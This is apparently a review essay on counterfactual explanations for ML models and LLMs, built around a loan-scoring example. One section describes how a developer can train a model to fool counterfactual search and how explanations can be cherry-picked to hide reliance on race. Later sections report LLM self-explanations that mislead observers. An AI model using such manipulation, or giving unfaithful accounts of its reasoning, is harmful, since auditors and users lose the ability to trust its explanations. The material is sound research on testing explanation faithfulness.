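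A partial remedy is to learn which features tend to vary together and reject changes that break the pattern. The CARE method does this, and it also keeps changes close to real data and lets users hold some features constant. *Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations* (Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden, 2022) reports a user study in which people considered CARE's explanations more practical than those of Wachter and colleagues' method. CARE differed in several ways and offered five suggestions per case, so the result doesn't show how much the links between features contributed. Correlation can also mislead, since two features may vary together without either affecting the other.

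### Showing several answers

Since no single distance measure is right, a system can show several counterfactuals. DiCE, a method by Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, searches for a set of them together. It penalises counterfactuals that miss the target output or lie far from the original input, and rewards sets whose members lie far from each other. It then returns as many features as possible to their original values while keeping the new output. *CounterFlowNet* (2026) instead builds each counterfactual in steps, first choosing which features to change and then their values, so it can handle numbers and categories in the same way.

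For A, a varied set might contain an income of 82, a debt ratio of 27, and a debt ratio of 35 with no missed payment. Together they show the officer that a change in either income or debt could have made up the shortfall, and that a clean record would have helped but would not have been enough on its own.

### When no answer exists, or the answer doesn't last

Sometimes no input meets all the conditions. For example, if only B's income may change, no income leads to approval, and an exact solver can prove this. A method without guarantees may fail to find a counterfactual that exists. For one person in Brughmans and colleagues' tests, one method found no counterfactual, although the other nine each found one. When such a method finds nothing, the system using it should report that without claiming that no change would have helped.

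The smallest change also tends to land exactly on the boundary between two outputs. With an income of 82, A scores 1.0, which is the boundary. Suppose the bank retrains the model, and each point of debt ratio above 30 now lowers the score by 0.11 instead of 0.10, while each point below 30 raises it by the same amount. The same application now scores 0.92, and the model refers it. The option with no missed payment and a debt ratio of 35 also fails, at 0.95, but the option with a debt ratio of 27 still works, at 1.03.

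A margin gives some protection against changes to the model. If the system had used a target score of 1.1, it would have reported an income of 84, which passes under both versions of the model but overstates what the original required. A bank should probably accept that overstatement when advising an applicant, who may need a year to raise their income. The officer should get the exact figure, because they want to know about the decision in front of them.

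A counterfactual can be in doubt even if the model is never retrained. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation* (2025) points out that several models can perform equally well at the same task, and that it isn't obvious how to choose a counterfactual when they disagree. If an equally accurate model would have approved A at an income of 70, the figure of 82 partly reflects the bank's choice of model.

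### When methods give different answers

The five options for A show that a user can have many explanations to choose from. Brughmans and colleagues measured this across methods by generating about 192,000 explanations for random forests and neural networks, including some from SHAP, anchors and the ten counterfactual methods.

One model predicted that a 26-year-old woman earned less than $50,000. Two methods changed the prediction just by giving her a capital gain of 8,614. Another changed her age to 50 and her capital gain to 28,533. GeCo changed her marital status, race and native country, and lowered her age to 17. Each set of changes does alter the model's prediction, but readers would form quite different ideas of how the model worked depending on which one they saw.

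On average, at least one of the ten methods left out 99.6% of the features in a case, so someone free to choose the method could keep almost any single feature out of the explanation. The figure is high largely because one method's omission is enough to count, and the method that made the fewest changes left out about 85% of the features on its own. The share of features that appeared in at least one method's explanation is more informative. It averaged 62% to 63%, so a person who wanted to blame a particular feature could often do so.

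The greater risk is avoiding changes to a feature, which can hide the model's reliance on it. A bank whose model relied on race could always show the counterfactual that changed only income. Wachter and colleagues also warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, even though one that changes race is evidence that the decision depended on it.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) attributes the disagreement to methods defining a minimal change differently. *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (2024) runs nine methods and selects one result by weighing several criteria. This makes the choice explicit, but someone must still decide how to trade off the criteria. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026)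 notes that many of the criteria conflict and suggests that people could make these trade-offs themselves.

When a model has few features, a simpler safeguard is to list every feature with the smallest change that would have been enough by itself. For A, the list would show an income of 82, a debt ratio of 27, and "not enough alone" for missed payments. Because the list includes every feature, nobody can hide one. But the list would be too long for a model with 50 features, and it wouldn't show which features matter only in combination.

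### Models built to mislead

A developer can choose a convenient explanation without changing the model, but *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that a developer could also train a model to exploit the search method. Gradient descent and similar methods improve an answer step by step, so the answer they reach depends on where they start. Slack and colleagues trained models for which these methods seemed to require equally large changes from two groups. After a slight alteration to one group's inputs, the same methods found changes 2 to 20 times smaller for that group. The models were no less accurate, and an auditor who checked only the unaltered inputs would have seen nothing wrong.

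Slack and colleagues found that adding noise to the starting point, restricting which features can change and using simpler models all made the search more reliable. An exact solver should resist this trick better. With an ordinary measure of distance, a small change to an application can change its distance to the nearest approved application by no more than the size of that change, so it can't turn a large true minimum into a small one. But a dishonest bank can still choose a convenient distance measure or set of constraints, and an officer can't detect that from one explanation.

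### When the confidence is the surprise

An officer may expect the right output and still be surprised by how sure the model is. Le and colleagues adapted counterfactuals to this case by keeping the output the same and changing only the confidence. They define confidence, U, as the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest outputs. If the user expected a confidence below some threshold T, the method minimises

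‖x − x′‖ + |U(x′) − T| subject to U(x′) < T and the same output as before

The double bars stand for Wachter and colleagues' scaled distance. The second term keeps the new confidence near the threshold, so the explanation doesn't go further than the user's question. If the user expected more confidence, the inequality reverses.

In one example, a model predicts with 57.8% confidence that a person with a service job earns less than $50,000. With two possible outputs, this means a probability of about 79% for the lower income and 21% for the higher. A user asks why the confidence isn't below 45%. The confidence would have been 42.1% if the person had worked in a skilled specialty and 30.1% if they had been a manager. In both cases, the model would still have predicted the lower income.

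Le and colleagues tested such explanations in two studies of 90 people each, one about income and the other about whether employees would leave their jobs. A third of the participants got no explanation, a third got a table like the example above, and a third got a graph of how confidence changed with one feature. Participants then either picked which of three people the model would be most confident about or answered that they didn't have enough information. They earned one point for a right answer and lost two for a wrong one.

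Both kinds of explanation improved scores and trust in both studies. The table and the graph produced similar scores, but people in the income study trusted the graph more and were more satisfied with it. The gain in scores is less impressive because an explanation could come close to giving the answer. For example, one question compared a service worker, a manager and a skilled specialist who were otherwise identical, and the matching table listed the model's confidence for those three jobs. Higher trust isn't clearly good either, since the studies didn't test whether people trusted the model more when it was right.

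The participants' written reasons are more useful for designing these explanations. People who saw tables often looked for the closest example instead of a trend. One table showed that the model's confidence that an employee would leave was higher at a daily pay rate of 400 than at the other rates listed. When asked about rates of 200, 201 and 247, one participant chose 247 because it was nearest to 400, although in this model lower pay meant higher confidence. Graphs made trends easier to see, but many people wouldn't assume that a line continued beyond its ends. Numbered categories such as "job level 2" caused most of the wrong answers about categories in the employee study, because people assumed that a higher number meant higher confidence.

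## Images, text and language models

The loan model has three inputs, and a change to any of them means something to a loan officer. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and a single value means little on its own. Suppose changing any one value by one brightness level, out of 255, moves a classifier's score by 0.0001. Changing every value by one level in the right direction would then move the score by 15, and nobody would see the difference in the photograph.

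In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) found that changes too small to notice made networks mislabel images they had labelled correctly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed this largely to tiny effects adding up. An image altered this way meets the definition of a targeted counterfactual, since it is very close to the original and can produce whichever class the user expected. But it doesn't help a user understand why the classifier chose "crow" rather than "blackbird", because the two images look identical.

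Words can't change by tiny amounts, as pixels can, and the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Deleting "never" from "the applicant has never missed a payment" reverses the meaning, while "this borrower's record is clean" means nearly the same as the original but shares almost no words with it. There are also too many possible edits for a program to check that no shorter one would have worked. Useful methods therefore change things that people recognise, such as a bird's beak, a concept like stripes, or a phrase.

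### Showing what the expected class looks like

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that takes the user's expected class as an input. If the classifier chose "crow" and the user expected "blackbird", the method takes a second image that the classifier labels as a blackbird and looks for parts of it to copy into the first. The network turns each image into a grid of cells, each a list of numbers describing one area. The method tries replacing each cell of the first image with each cell of the second, keeps the swap that most raises the score for "blackbird", and repeats until the output changes. The user then sees the swapped regions side by side, for example the two birds' beaks.

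A 7-by-7 grid allows 2,401 first swaps. The result also depends on the second image, because a photograph of a blackbird from behind shows no beak to swap in. Since the swap happens inside the network, there may be no realistic photograph that would have the same effect.

*SCOUT* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2020) avoids the search. It highlights regions that count strongly towards the predicted class and weakly towards the expected one, giving more weight to regions where the classifier is confident. It then does the reverse on an image of the expected class. This is much faster than searching, but the method never runs a changed image through the classifier, so it produces a contrastive explanation rather than a counterfactual, and validity does not apply.

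*CoCoX* (Akula, Wang and Zhu, 2020) explains an image classifier's output with a "fault-line", the smallest set of concepts to add to or remove from an image so that the classifier gives a specified other class. For example, a horse might need stripes before the classifier would label it a zebra. *CX-ToM* (Akula and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a dialogue, in which the system estimates what the user has understood so far and uses that estimate to choose the next fault-line.

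The user-study results for these methods are now mainly of historical interest. Goyal and colleagues used their explanations to teach people to tell bird species apart. These people then identified about 79% of new images correctly, compared with 74% for those shown heat maps of influential regions and 71% for those shown no explanations, but the differences were not statistically significant. Akula and colleagues reported that people who saw fault-lines predicted the classifier's outputs better, and were more satisfied, than people who saw heat maps and other explanations of the time. The classifiers were older convolutional networks, and neither result shows whether the explanations help someone who has just seen an unexpected label.

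The smallest meaningful change may not be what people want either. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) cites two user studies by Delaney and colleagues in which people edited misclassified images. People tended to make larger and more meaningful changes than the algorithms did.

### Erasing concepts inside the network

Canizales and colleagues combine concepts with sufficient sets and change sets. They edit the network's internal description of an image, not the image itself. The first part of an image classifier turns the image into a long list of numbers, and the last part turns that list into a class. Many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of these lists, so a program can measure how strongly a concept such as "harbour" is present and erase it by setting its strength to zero.

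The method finds these directions without labelled images by using CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. It encodes captions that mention harbours with CLIP's text encoder and averages the results. A simple fitted formula then translates between CLIP's lists of numbers and the classifier's.

The method looks for the smallest sets of concepts that preserve the class when all the others are erased, and the smallest sets whose erasure changes the class. Because checking every combination would take too long, Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the output away from the original class. Under this assumption, a single run with everything else erased shows whether a set is sufficient. They report evidence that the assumption is reasonable for their models, but it isn't guaranteed to hold.

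They tested CLIP itself and two older image classifiers, ResNet18 and VGG19, on images of everyday objects and animals and on satellite images. A few short explanations covered most of the images in each group and also applied to new images. For some correctly labelled ships, "harbour" alone was enough to keep the label. A user who expected "ship" might still want to know this, because a classifier that relies on harbours could easily fail on a ship in dry dock.

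The method is less suited to explaining unexpected outputs, because its change sets can switch the output to any other class, not just the one the user expected. For misclassified images, however, the paper looks for concepts whose erasure corrects the label, which gives a targeted explanation if the user expected the correct one. Because the method only erases concepts, it can test whether removing stripes stops a classifier from choosing "zebra", but not whether adding stripes to a horse would produce that label. Erasing one concept can also alter the strength of others, so the measured effect may partly come from those changes.

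### Editing text towards a label

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2021) presents MiCE, which edits a text until a classifier gives a chosen label. MiCE first trains a language model as an editor by hiding the words that matter most to the classifier and teaching the model to fill the gaps to fit a given label. To explain a new case, MiCE gives the editor the expected label, hides a share of the important words, and runs the classifier on the edited text. It adjusts the share to find the smallest one that makes the classifier give the expected label.

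On film reviews, nearly all of MiCE's edits produced the target label. Some changed only a numerical rating, such as a score out of ten, showing that the classifier relied heavily on those numbers. Such an edit could show a user who expected "positive" that the score had influenced the classifier more than the praise had.

Counterfactuals are harder to generate for specialist text. Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem (2025), in *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*, compared three types of generator on central bank statements. Both experts and non-experts preferred methods that made minimal changes, but the methods may not have handled the vocabulary well enough to produce plausible text. For example, if a bank describes inflation risks as "tilted to the upside", changing "upside" to "downside" gives a natural sentence, but changing it to "good" doesn't,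 even if the classifier gives the expected label.

The preference for minimal text edits seems to conflict with the larger changes that people made to images. However, one group judged edits while the other made them. A single changed word is also easy to see and understand, but a small change to a picture often isn't.

### Asking a language model for its own counterfactual

A language model can write its own edits, so people can also ask it for counterfactual explanations of its own answers. To test such an explanation, researchers first have the model answer a question. They then give it a different answer and ask it to change the input so that it would have given that answer instead. Finally, they run the model on the changed input and check whether it gives the requested answer.

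In an example from Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B solved a problem about the final weight of a box of sweets. The box starts with 2 pounds of jelly beans, brownies triple the weight, another 2 pounds of jelly beans are added, and gummy worms double the total. The model correctly answered 16. Asked to revise the problem so that the answer became 25, it changed the first 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, but the model answered 26. Starting with 3.5 pounds would have given 25.

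They tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets. The table leaves out the smaller of the two Gemma models, which rarely produced a usable edit on three of the datasets. The last column gives the edit distance for valid edits only, as a percentage of the longer text's length.

| Task | Valid edits, worst to best model | Size of valid edits |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 42–99% | 42–80% |
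| Sentiment of financial tweets | 65–88% | 34–57% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 23–87% | 29–41% |
| Yes-or-no decisions about people | 33–90% | 14–61% |
| Whether someone earns over $50,000 | 6–100% | 5–69% |
| School mathematics | 0–13% | 5–29% |

Within each model family, the larger version had higher validity in 12 of 18 comparisons, although the paper's discussion describes the opposite trend. The results also changed a lot when the model could still see the earlier conversation during the final step. On the mathematics problems, the larger Mistral model's validity rose from 0% to 86%, probably because it could see which answer it was supposed to give. A fair test therefore needs a new conversation for the final step.

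These figures show whether an edit worked, but not whether a smaller one would have worked too. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) measured this in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, using three datasets small enough to run a model on every possible input. Each dataset had two to four features and fewer than 2,000 cases, so the researchers could find the smallest change that would produce the other answer in every case. They asked seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3, first for any change that would do this, then for the smallest one.

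They measured distance by dividing each feature's change by its full range and averaging over the features. The overshoot is the distance beyond the smallest change that works. For example, the smallest change that would get applicant A's loan approved is lowering the debt ratio from 38 to 27, a distance of 6%. A counterfactual with an income of 100, no debt and no missed payments would also be valid, but its distance is 44%, an overshoot of 38%.

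Averaged over the seven models, the results were:

| Task | Any change: valid | Any change: overshoot | Smallest change: valid | Smallest change: overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 13% | 36% | 2% |
| House prices | 96% | 36% | 20% | 3% |
| Heart disease | 98% | 36% | 27% | 2% |

When the models were free to make any change, they often made an extreme one, like giving applicant A a perfect application. Asked what would put a house above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest possible house, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little, and the answer stayed the same. This second failure is probably worse for users, because an officer might recognise a perfect application as a trivial explanation but would have no reason to doubt a small, precise and false one.

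Mayne and colleagues read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces and found that the model never tried to predict its own answer. It treated the decision as if another model had made it. Telling it to predict its own answers raised validity on house prices only from 21% to 23%. Unstable answers did not explain the failures, at least for Llama 3.3 70B, because 91% of its failed edits on the income task still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Arithmetic was not the main problem either, since o3 made no mistakes in a separate test of the distance measure.

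The most recent of these tests, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, covers ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest model in each family produced edits that changed its own answer in 4% to 51% of cases, depending on the task, and the largest did so in 87% to 94%. Nobody knew the smallest possible edit for these texts, so some successful edits may have changed more than necessary, as in the house price test. Asking the model to name the important words first and then change only those had mixed effects. For the largest Qwen model on film reviews, the edits stayed closer to the original, but the share that changed its answer fell from 94% to 83%.

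The strongest model these three studies tested, o3, dates from April 2025, so validity may well be higher in current leading models. A system can also check the suggested edit instead of relying on the model's knowledge of itself. It can run the edit in a new conversation, then undo parts of it for as long as the model still gives the expected answer. For applicant A, this could reduce the edit from the perfect application to a debt ratio of 27.

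### Predicting answers from an explanation

Most explanations from language models are prose rather than edited inputs. They can still be tested by changing the input and checking whether someone who has read the explanation can predict the model's new answer. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) call this counterfactual simulatability.

In one example, GPT-4 answered that it would be hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is not commonly eaten there. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it answered the opposite. The explanation was reasonable but gave readers a false idea of what the model would do.

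Chen and colleagues generated related questions and asked observers to infer the model's answer to each from the explanation, setting aside questions the explanation didn't settle. Precision is the share of the remaining questions where the inference matched the model's answer. On yes-or-no questions that needed several steps of reasoning, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. It fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made a model justify an answer it hadn't given, so the test can detect bad explanations. Precision had almost no correlation (0.01 to 0.02) with how convincing people found an explanation, which suggests that training models to write explanations people like would not make the explanations more accurate.

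However, observers might have guessed many of these answers without any explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore describe tests in which the observer predicts twice, first without the explanation and then with it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the difference into a score:

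gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 30%, the share of mistakes it corrects (0.06 / 0.20).

Researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. The changed inputs were mostly other cases from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Five language models acted as observers. Every model's explanations helped the observers, with gains of 11% to 37%, but 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

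This result is more encouraging than those of the self-edit tests, but the task is also easier. A targeted counterfactual requires the model to identify the exact age at which its answer would change. An explanation can help an observer without that, by showing that age matters a lot.

Researchers disagree about whether models have private knowledge of themselves. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped observers more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so they found no sign of private knowledge. Both findings could be true, because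 a model might reveal something in an explanation that it can't use when answering a direct question about itself.

The same training made models much better at predicting whether a given edit would change their answers. Training them to write full explanations worked less well, because the explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones with confident, specific counterfactuals that were often wrong. Three tools that read a model's internal activity didn't help observers. Their outputs usually showed the feature and the behaviour, but almost never showed that one caused the other.

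An explanation can also be useful without describing the model that receives it. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, added explanations to worked examples in a prompt and measured the accuracy of the model's answers. They compared explanations written by people, by the model being tested and by another model. On classification tasks, explanations often raised accuracy, and those from another model often worked as well as human ones. The results don't show which explanations would help a person understand an unexpected output.

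### When the expected output is free-form text

So far, the user could pick the expected answer from a short list or give it as a number. Suppose instead that a language model drafts a memo about applicant A. The officer expected it to recommend approval, but it recommends declining. The officer had no exact wording in mind, so the expectation describes a property that thousands of different memos could share.

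In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat an expectation as a set of acceptable outputs. They split a model's explanation into small units of content, such as "include the key event" or "include quotes". If a new article contains a key event and quotes, a reader of the explanation would expect the model's summary to include both, in any wording. Precision is the share of these expected units that appear in the new output.

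Precision was 81% to 89% for GPT-4 Turbo's news summaries, depending on whether the explanation came before or after the answer. For medical advice, it was 51% to 59%. Limpijankit and colleagues think the method suits tasks that depend on a skill better than tasks that depend on knowledge. A rule about quotes applies to most news articles, but advice for a long-lasting runny nose may change completely with one new symptom. Their program also split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the model.

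For a targeted counterfactual, a person or another language model can judge whether each answer has the expected property, which turns free-form text into a yes-or-no output. Because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, the system should collect several answers and calculate the share that have the property. It then looks for the smallest edit to the prompt that raises this share to a required level, such as 80%.

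Karvonen and colleagues use judged properties in this way, though they look for causes of surprising behaviour rather than the smallest edit. Their program collects 30 answers to each of many prompts, flags behaviour that another model rates as unexpected, and tests 5 to 15 edits to find the cause. In one case, a user wanted a lighthearted comedy but got a story of psychological decline. When the program changed the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" in the prompt to "I love being accepted", the story remained a comedy. This edit is a targeted counterfactual for a reader who expected a comedy, and is short enough to understand at once.

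The judge should look for what the user expected, not just for the absence of what surprised them. In another case, Gemma 3 27B explained code that produces random whole numbers from 2 to 11, but gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. The code misleadingly called its two settings "max" and "min". When the program renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. But an answer can avoid that error without being right, for example by not mentioning a range. The judge should therefore check for "2 to 11" if the user expected that range, just as it should check for "approve", not just "not decline", if an officer expected approval.

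With 30 answers and a true share near 50%, random variation will often throw the measured share off by 9 percentage points or more. Karvonen and colleagues therefore count an edit as having an effect only if it moves the share by at least 50 points, and as having no effect if it moves the share by 15 or less. They drop the cases in between. They also filter out edits that change several things at once, and unstable details such as a character's name switching from Sarah to Anna after a minor rewording.

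Choosing which property to check still takes judgement. If the officer expected the memo to recommend approval and mention the missed payment, the judge has to check for both. Otherwise the system might delete the missed payment from the prompt and count the resulting approval as a success.

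## Deciding whether the user, the model or the input is wrong

The officer expected the model to approve applicant A, who has an income of 60, a debt ratio of 38 and one missed payment, but the model declined. In the counterfactual, the model approves A with a debt ratio of 27. This shows how far the model's decision is from the officer's expectation, but not which one is right. The missed payment may be a mistake in A's file, the officer may have misjudged how the model counts debt, or the model may give missed payments too much weight.

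### Finding the error

| Possible error | How to check | What to correct |
|---|---|---|
| The file lists a missed payment that A actually made | Ask the lender for its payment records | A's file, and other files with data from that lender |
| The officer misjudges how the model counts debt | Have the officer predict the output for an application where only the debt ratio is unusual | The officer's picture of the model |
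| The model gives missed payments too much weight | Compare how often similar past borrowers repaid, with and without a missed payment | The training data, and then the model |

It makes sense to check the file first, because this takes little effort and checking the user or the model is pointless if the data is wrong. Counterfactuals can show which entries are worth checking. Without the missed payment, A would score 0.7 and the model would refer the case, so checking that entry against the lender's records could change the decision.

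To test the officer's understanding of the model, the system could ask them to predict its decision for an applicant with an income of 50, a debt ratio of 50 and no missed payments. The model scores this application −1 and declines it. An officer who predicts a referral is probably underestimating how much weight the model gives to debt. If the officer predicts this case and several others correctly, they understand the model but think it should decide differently, and explaining it again won't resolve the disagreement.

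The officer may also be inconsistent. *Talking Back* (2025) discusses Frank, a system that challenges users when they label a new example differently from a very similar earlier one. The user can change either label or keep both. A bank's system could likewise show the officer a similar applicant they turned down last month. *Talking Back* also considers letting the user explain how the two examples differ, which might reveal something missing from A's file.

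Checking the model takes the most work. Suppose many of the missed payments in the training data came from a town where the main employer closed, and many borrowers there later defaulted. The model may then have learned a weight of 0.8 for missed payments when 0.3 would be right for borrowers elsewhere. The bank could compare repayment rates among similar borrowers outside the town. But it doesn't know whether the applicants it declined would have repaid, so it might have to approve a few borderline ones at random to find out.

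More than one of the user, the model and the input can be wrong. If the missed payment had a weight of 0.3, A would score 0.4, and even with a weight of zero A would score only 0.7. So correcting a mistake about the missed payment, whether in the file or in the model, would not have been enough for an approval. If the lender confirms that A paid on time, the officer was right to question the decline but should not have expected an approval, unless the model also handles income or debt incorrectly.

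### Correcting the user's picture

If the officer has misunderstood the model, most of a full explanation of it would have nothing to do with A. Model reconciliation is a way to choose what to explain. It comes from automated planning, where a program works out a series of actions to reach a goal. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that people judge a plan by their own understanding of the task, which may differ from the system's.

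Let M_R be the system's model of the task. It contains the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. M_H is the user's version, and π* is the system's plan, the cheapest one under M_R. An explanation is a set of corrections that turns M_H into an updated model M′ where

C(π*, M′) = the lowest cost of any plan under M′

C is the cost of a plan, which is infinite if the plan doesn't work. Each correction must agree with the system's model, M_R, so the system can't invent facts. The best explanation is the smallest set of corrections that meets the condition. Once the user accepts these corrections, the system's plan is also the best plan under the user's model.

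Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to carry a block to another place. It must tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves, or it may fall over. Tucking in the arm also lowers the body, so the robot plans to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down. A user who doesn't know this sees no reason to tuck. The user needs only one correction, that the robot can't move unless its arm is tucked in.

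That correction can fail later if the user learns that the body must also be low, but not that tucking lowers it, because they will then think the plan is missing a step. A longer explanation that includes both facts avoids this. It remains valid whatever else the user learns, so it is probably the better choice for someone who will use the system for years.

A program can find the smallest explanation by trying sets of corrections and solving the planning problem again for each one. In tests on four block-stacking problems, the search took 2 to 19 seconds when the two models differed in three ways. With ten differences, it took between 48 seconds and almost two hours.

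*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that reconciliation doesn't depend on how the task is represented, so the idea can be adapted to the loan model. Suppose the officer believes that each point of debt ratio above 30 costs 0.02 instead of 0.10, that a missed payment costs 0.2 instead of 0.8, and that each extra thousand of income adds 0.04 instead of 0.05. In the officer's picture, A scores 1.04 and deserves approval. Here is what happens as the system corrects these beliefs:

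| Beliefs corrected | A's score in the officer's picture | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.04 | Approve |
| Debt | 0.40 | Refer |
| Missed payments | 0.44 | Refer |
| Debt and missed payments | −0.20 | Decline |

The smallest explanation of the decline therefore corrects the officer's beliefs about debt and missed payments. This reconciliation changes what the officer believes about the model until those beliefs lead to "decline" for A's application as it stands, whereas a counterfactual explanation changes the application until the model outputs "approve". Reconciliation has the advantage that the officer can use the corrected beliefs for the next applicant. But the officer is still wrong about income, and would now expect a referral for someone with an income of 90, a debt ratio of 40 and one missed payment, whom the model would approve.

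Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested reconciliation with people in a later paper, also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In one study, 22 people had to justify a robot's route through a damaged building to a teammate with an outdated map by marking changes on the map. Most people given no length limit marked every difference, while most people asked to be brief marked only the fewest differences needed to show that the route was the best one. In another study, 27 people judged whether a robot's routes were the best available, and those who asked for map corrections usually judged correctly. The robot's map was always accurate, so the studies don't show whether people would notice a false correction.

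The method also needs to know how the user understands the task, and a few test questions reveal only parts of that. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) raises this problem. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) avoids it by treating the user's question as an extra condition on the plan, so the system doesn't need to know why the user asked. If the user asks why the robot tucks in its arm, the system looks for a plan without that step and reports that there isn't one.

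### When the system needs correcting

Chakraborti and colleagues mostly assume that the user is the one to correct. Belle (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans*, assumes the opposite, and derives reconciliation from counterfactuals about actions. If a statement φ is true after a series of actions δ, a counterfactual explanation is the series δ′ that solves

minimise dist(δ, δ′) subject to φ being false after δ′

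The distance between two plans can be the difference in the number of actions, in the number of changeable properties they involve, or both. For example, a robot picks up a sturdy object and drops it, and the object doesn't break. The closest plan with the opposite result adds one step, rapidly cooling the object to make it fragile before dropping it.

Belle then applies the same idea to knowledge, looking for the smallest change after which the robot would know that φ is true. Suppose the robot drops an object without knowing that it is glass. The object breaks, but the robot's stored facts don't imply that it would. To fix this, the robot could test the material before dropping the object, or the user could tell it that the object is glass. If the robot has a false fact stored, the user must also remove that fact.

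For A, the missing action would be fetching the lender's records before scoring the application, and the false fact would be the missed payment. Belle suggests adding facts only when no extra check would supply them. This seems right for a bank too, because the system then doesn't have to rely on the officer's word. However, Belle treats the user's knowledge as the truth, so it can't establish that the system is wrong. It can only identify what to correct once somebody has established that.

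In practice, either side may need correcting. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) argues that neither a person nor a robot is likely to start with a complete picture of a task. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a two-way system for a wheelchair with a robotic arm. When a user asks why the robot can't do something, the system checks these possibilities in order:

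1. The robot has no record of that kind of object.
2. The robot can do it after all, so there is no real disagreement.
3. The robot hasn't located the object in the room.
4. Something else has to happen first, or the robot was never trained to do it.

A language model matches the user's words to the robot's records, so the system doesn't need a full description of what the user believes. The user can accept the explanation or object to it. If they reply that a drawer is closed, for example, the system changes its record of the drawer. If they mention an object that the robot hasn't found, the system looks for it in the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, it adds the object anyway. Trusting the user is reasonable when they can see the drawer, but an officer can't see whether A made a payment two years ago.

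### Editing the input to test the model

Experts can also look for flaws in a model by changing an input and checking whether the output responds as they would expect from their expertise. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) describes a tool that lets clinicians do this with a neural network that sorts single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram into one normal and three abnormal types. For each heartbeat, the tool displays the 50 most similar ones from the training data and their types. Clinicians can stretch, compress, amplify or dampen all or part of the heartbeat and see how the similar heartbeats and the output change. The researchers chose these four edits with a cardiologist, because doctors think about a heartbeat's shape rather than individual measurements.

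Eleven physicians and three medical students tried three versions of the tool. The baseline version highlighted the parts of the heartbeat that LIME rated as important and gave the probability of the predicted type. Each version came with 12 heartbeats, four of which the network had classified wrongly. The table shows how often participants agreed with the network:

| Version | Network right | Network wrong |
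|---|---|---|
| Highlighted parts and a probability | 64% | 73% |
| Similar heartbeats | 70% | 48% |
| Similar heartbeats and the editor | 67% | 50% |

With the baseline, half of the participants convinced themselves to abandon a correct first impression and match a wrong prediction. Showing similar heartbeats seems to have made people more cautious, and adding the editor didn't further reduce agreement with wrong predictions. The comparison is rough because the editor always came last and each person saw only four wrong predictions per version.

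Ten of the 14 participants used the editor to test specific ideas. Some made several small edits to see how stable a prediction was, and one trusted the network less after a small change quickly turned an abnormal beat into a normal one. Other edits were hard to interpret because changes that should have made a heartbeat look more abnormal sometimes moved the output towards "normal", probably because 89% of the training examples were normal. Participants rightly relied less on the network in these cases, but couldn't tell what had gone wrong. The students often didn't know what to test, and the paper suggests that automatically generated counterfactuals could give people a starting point.

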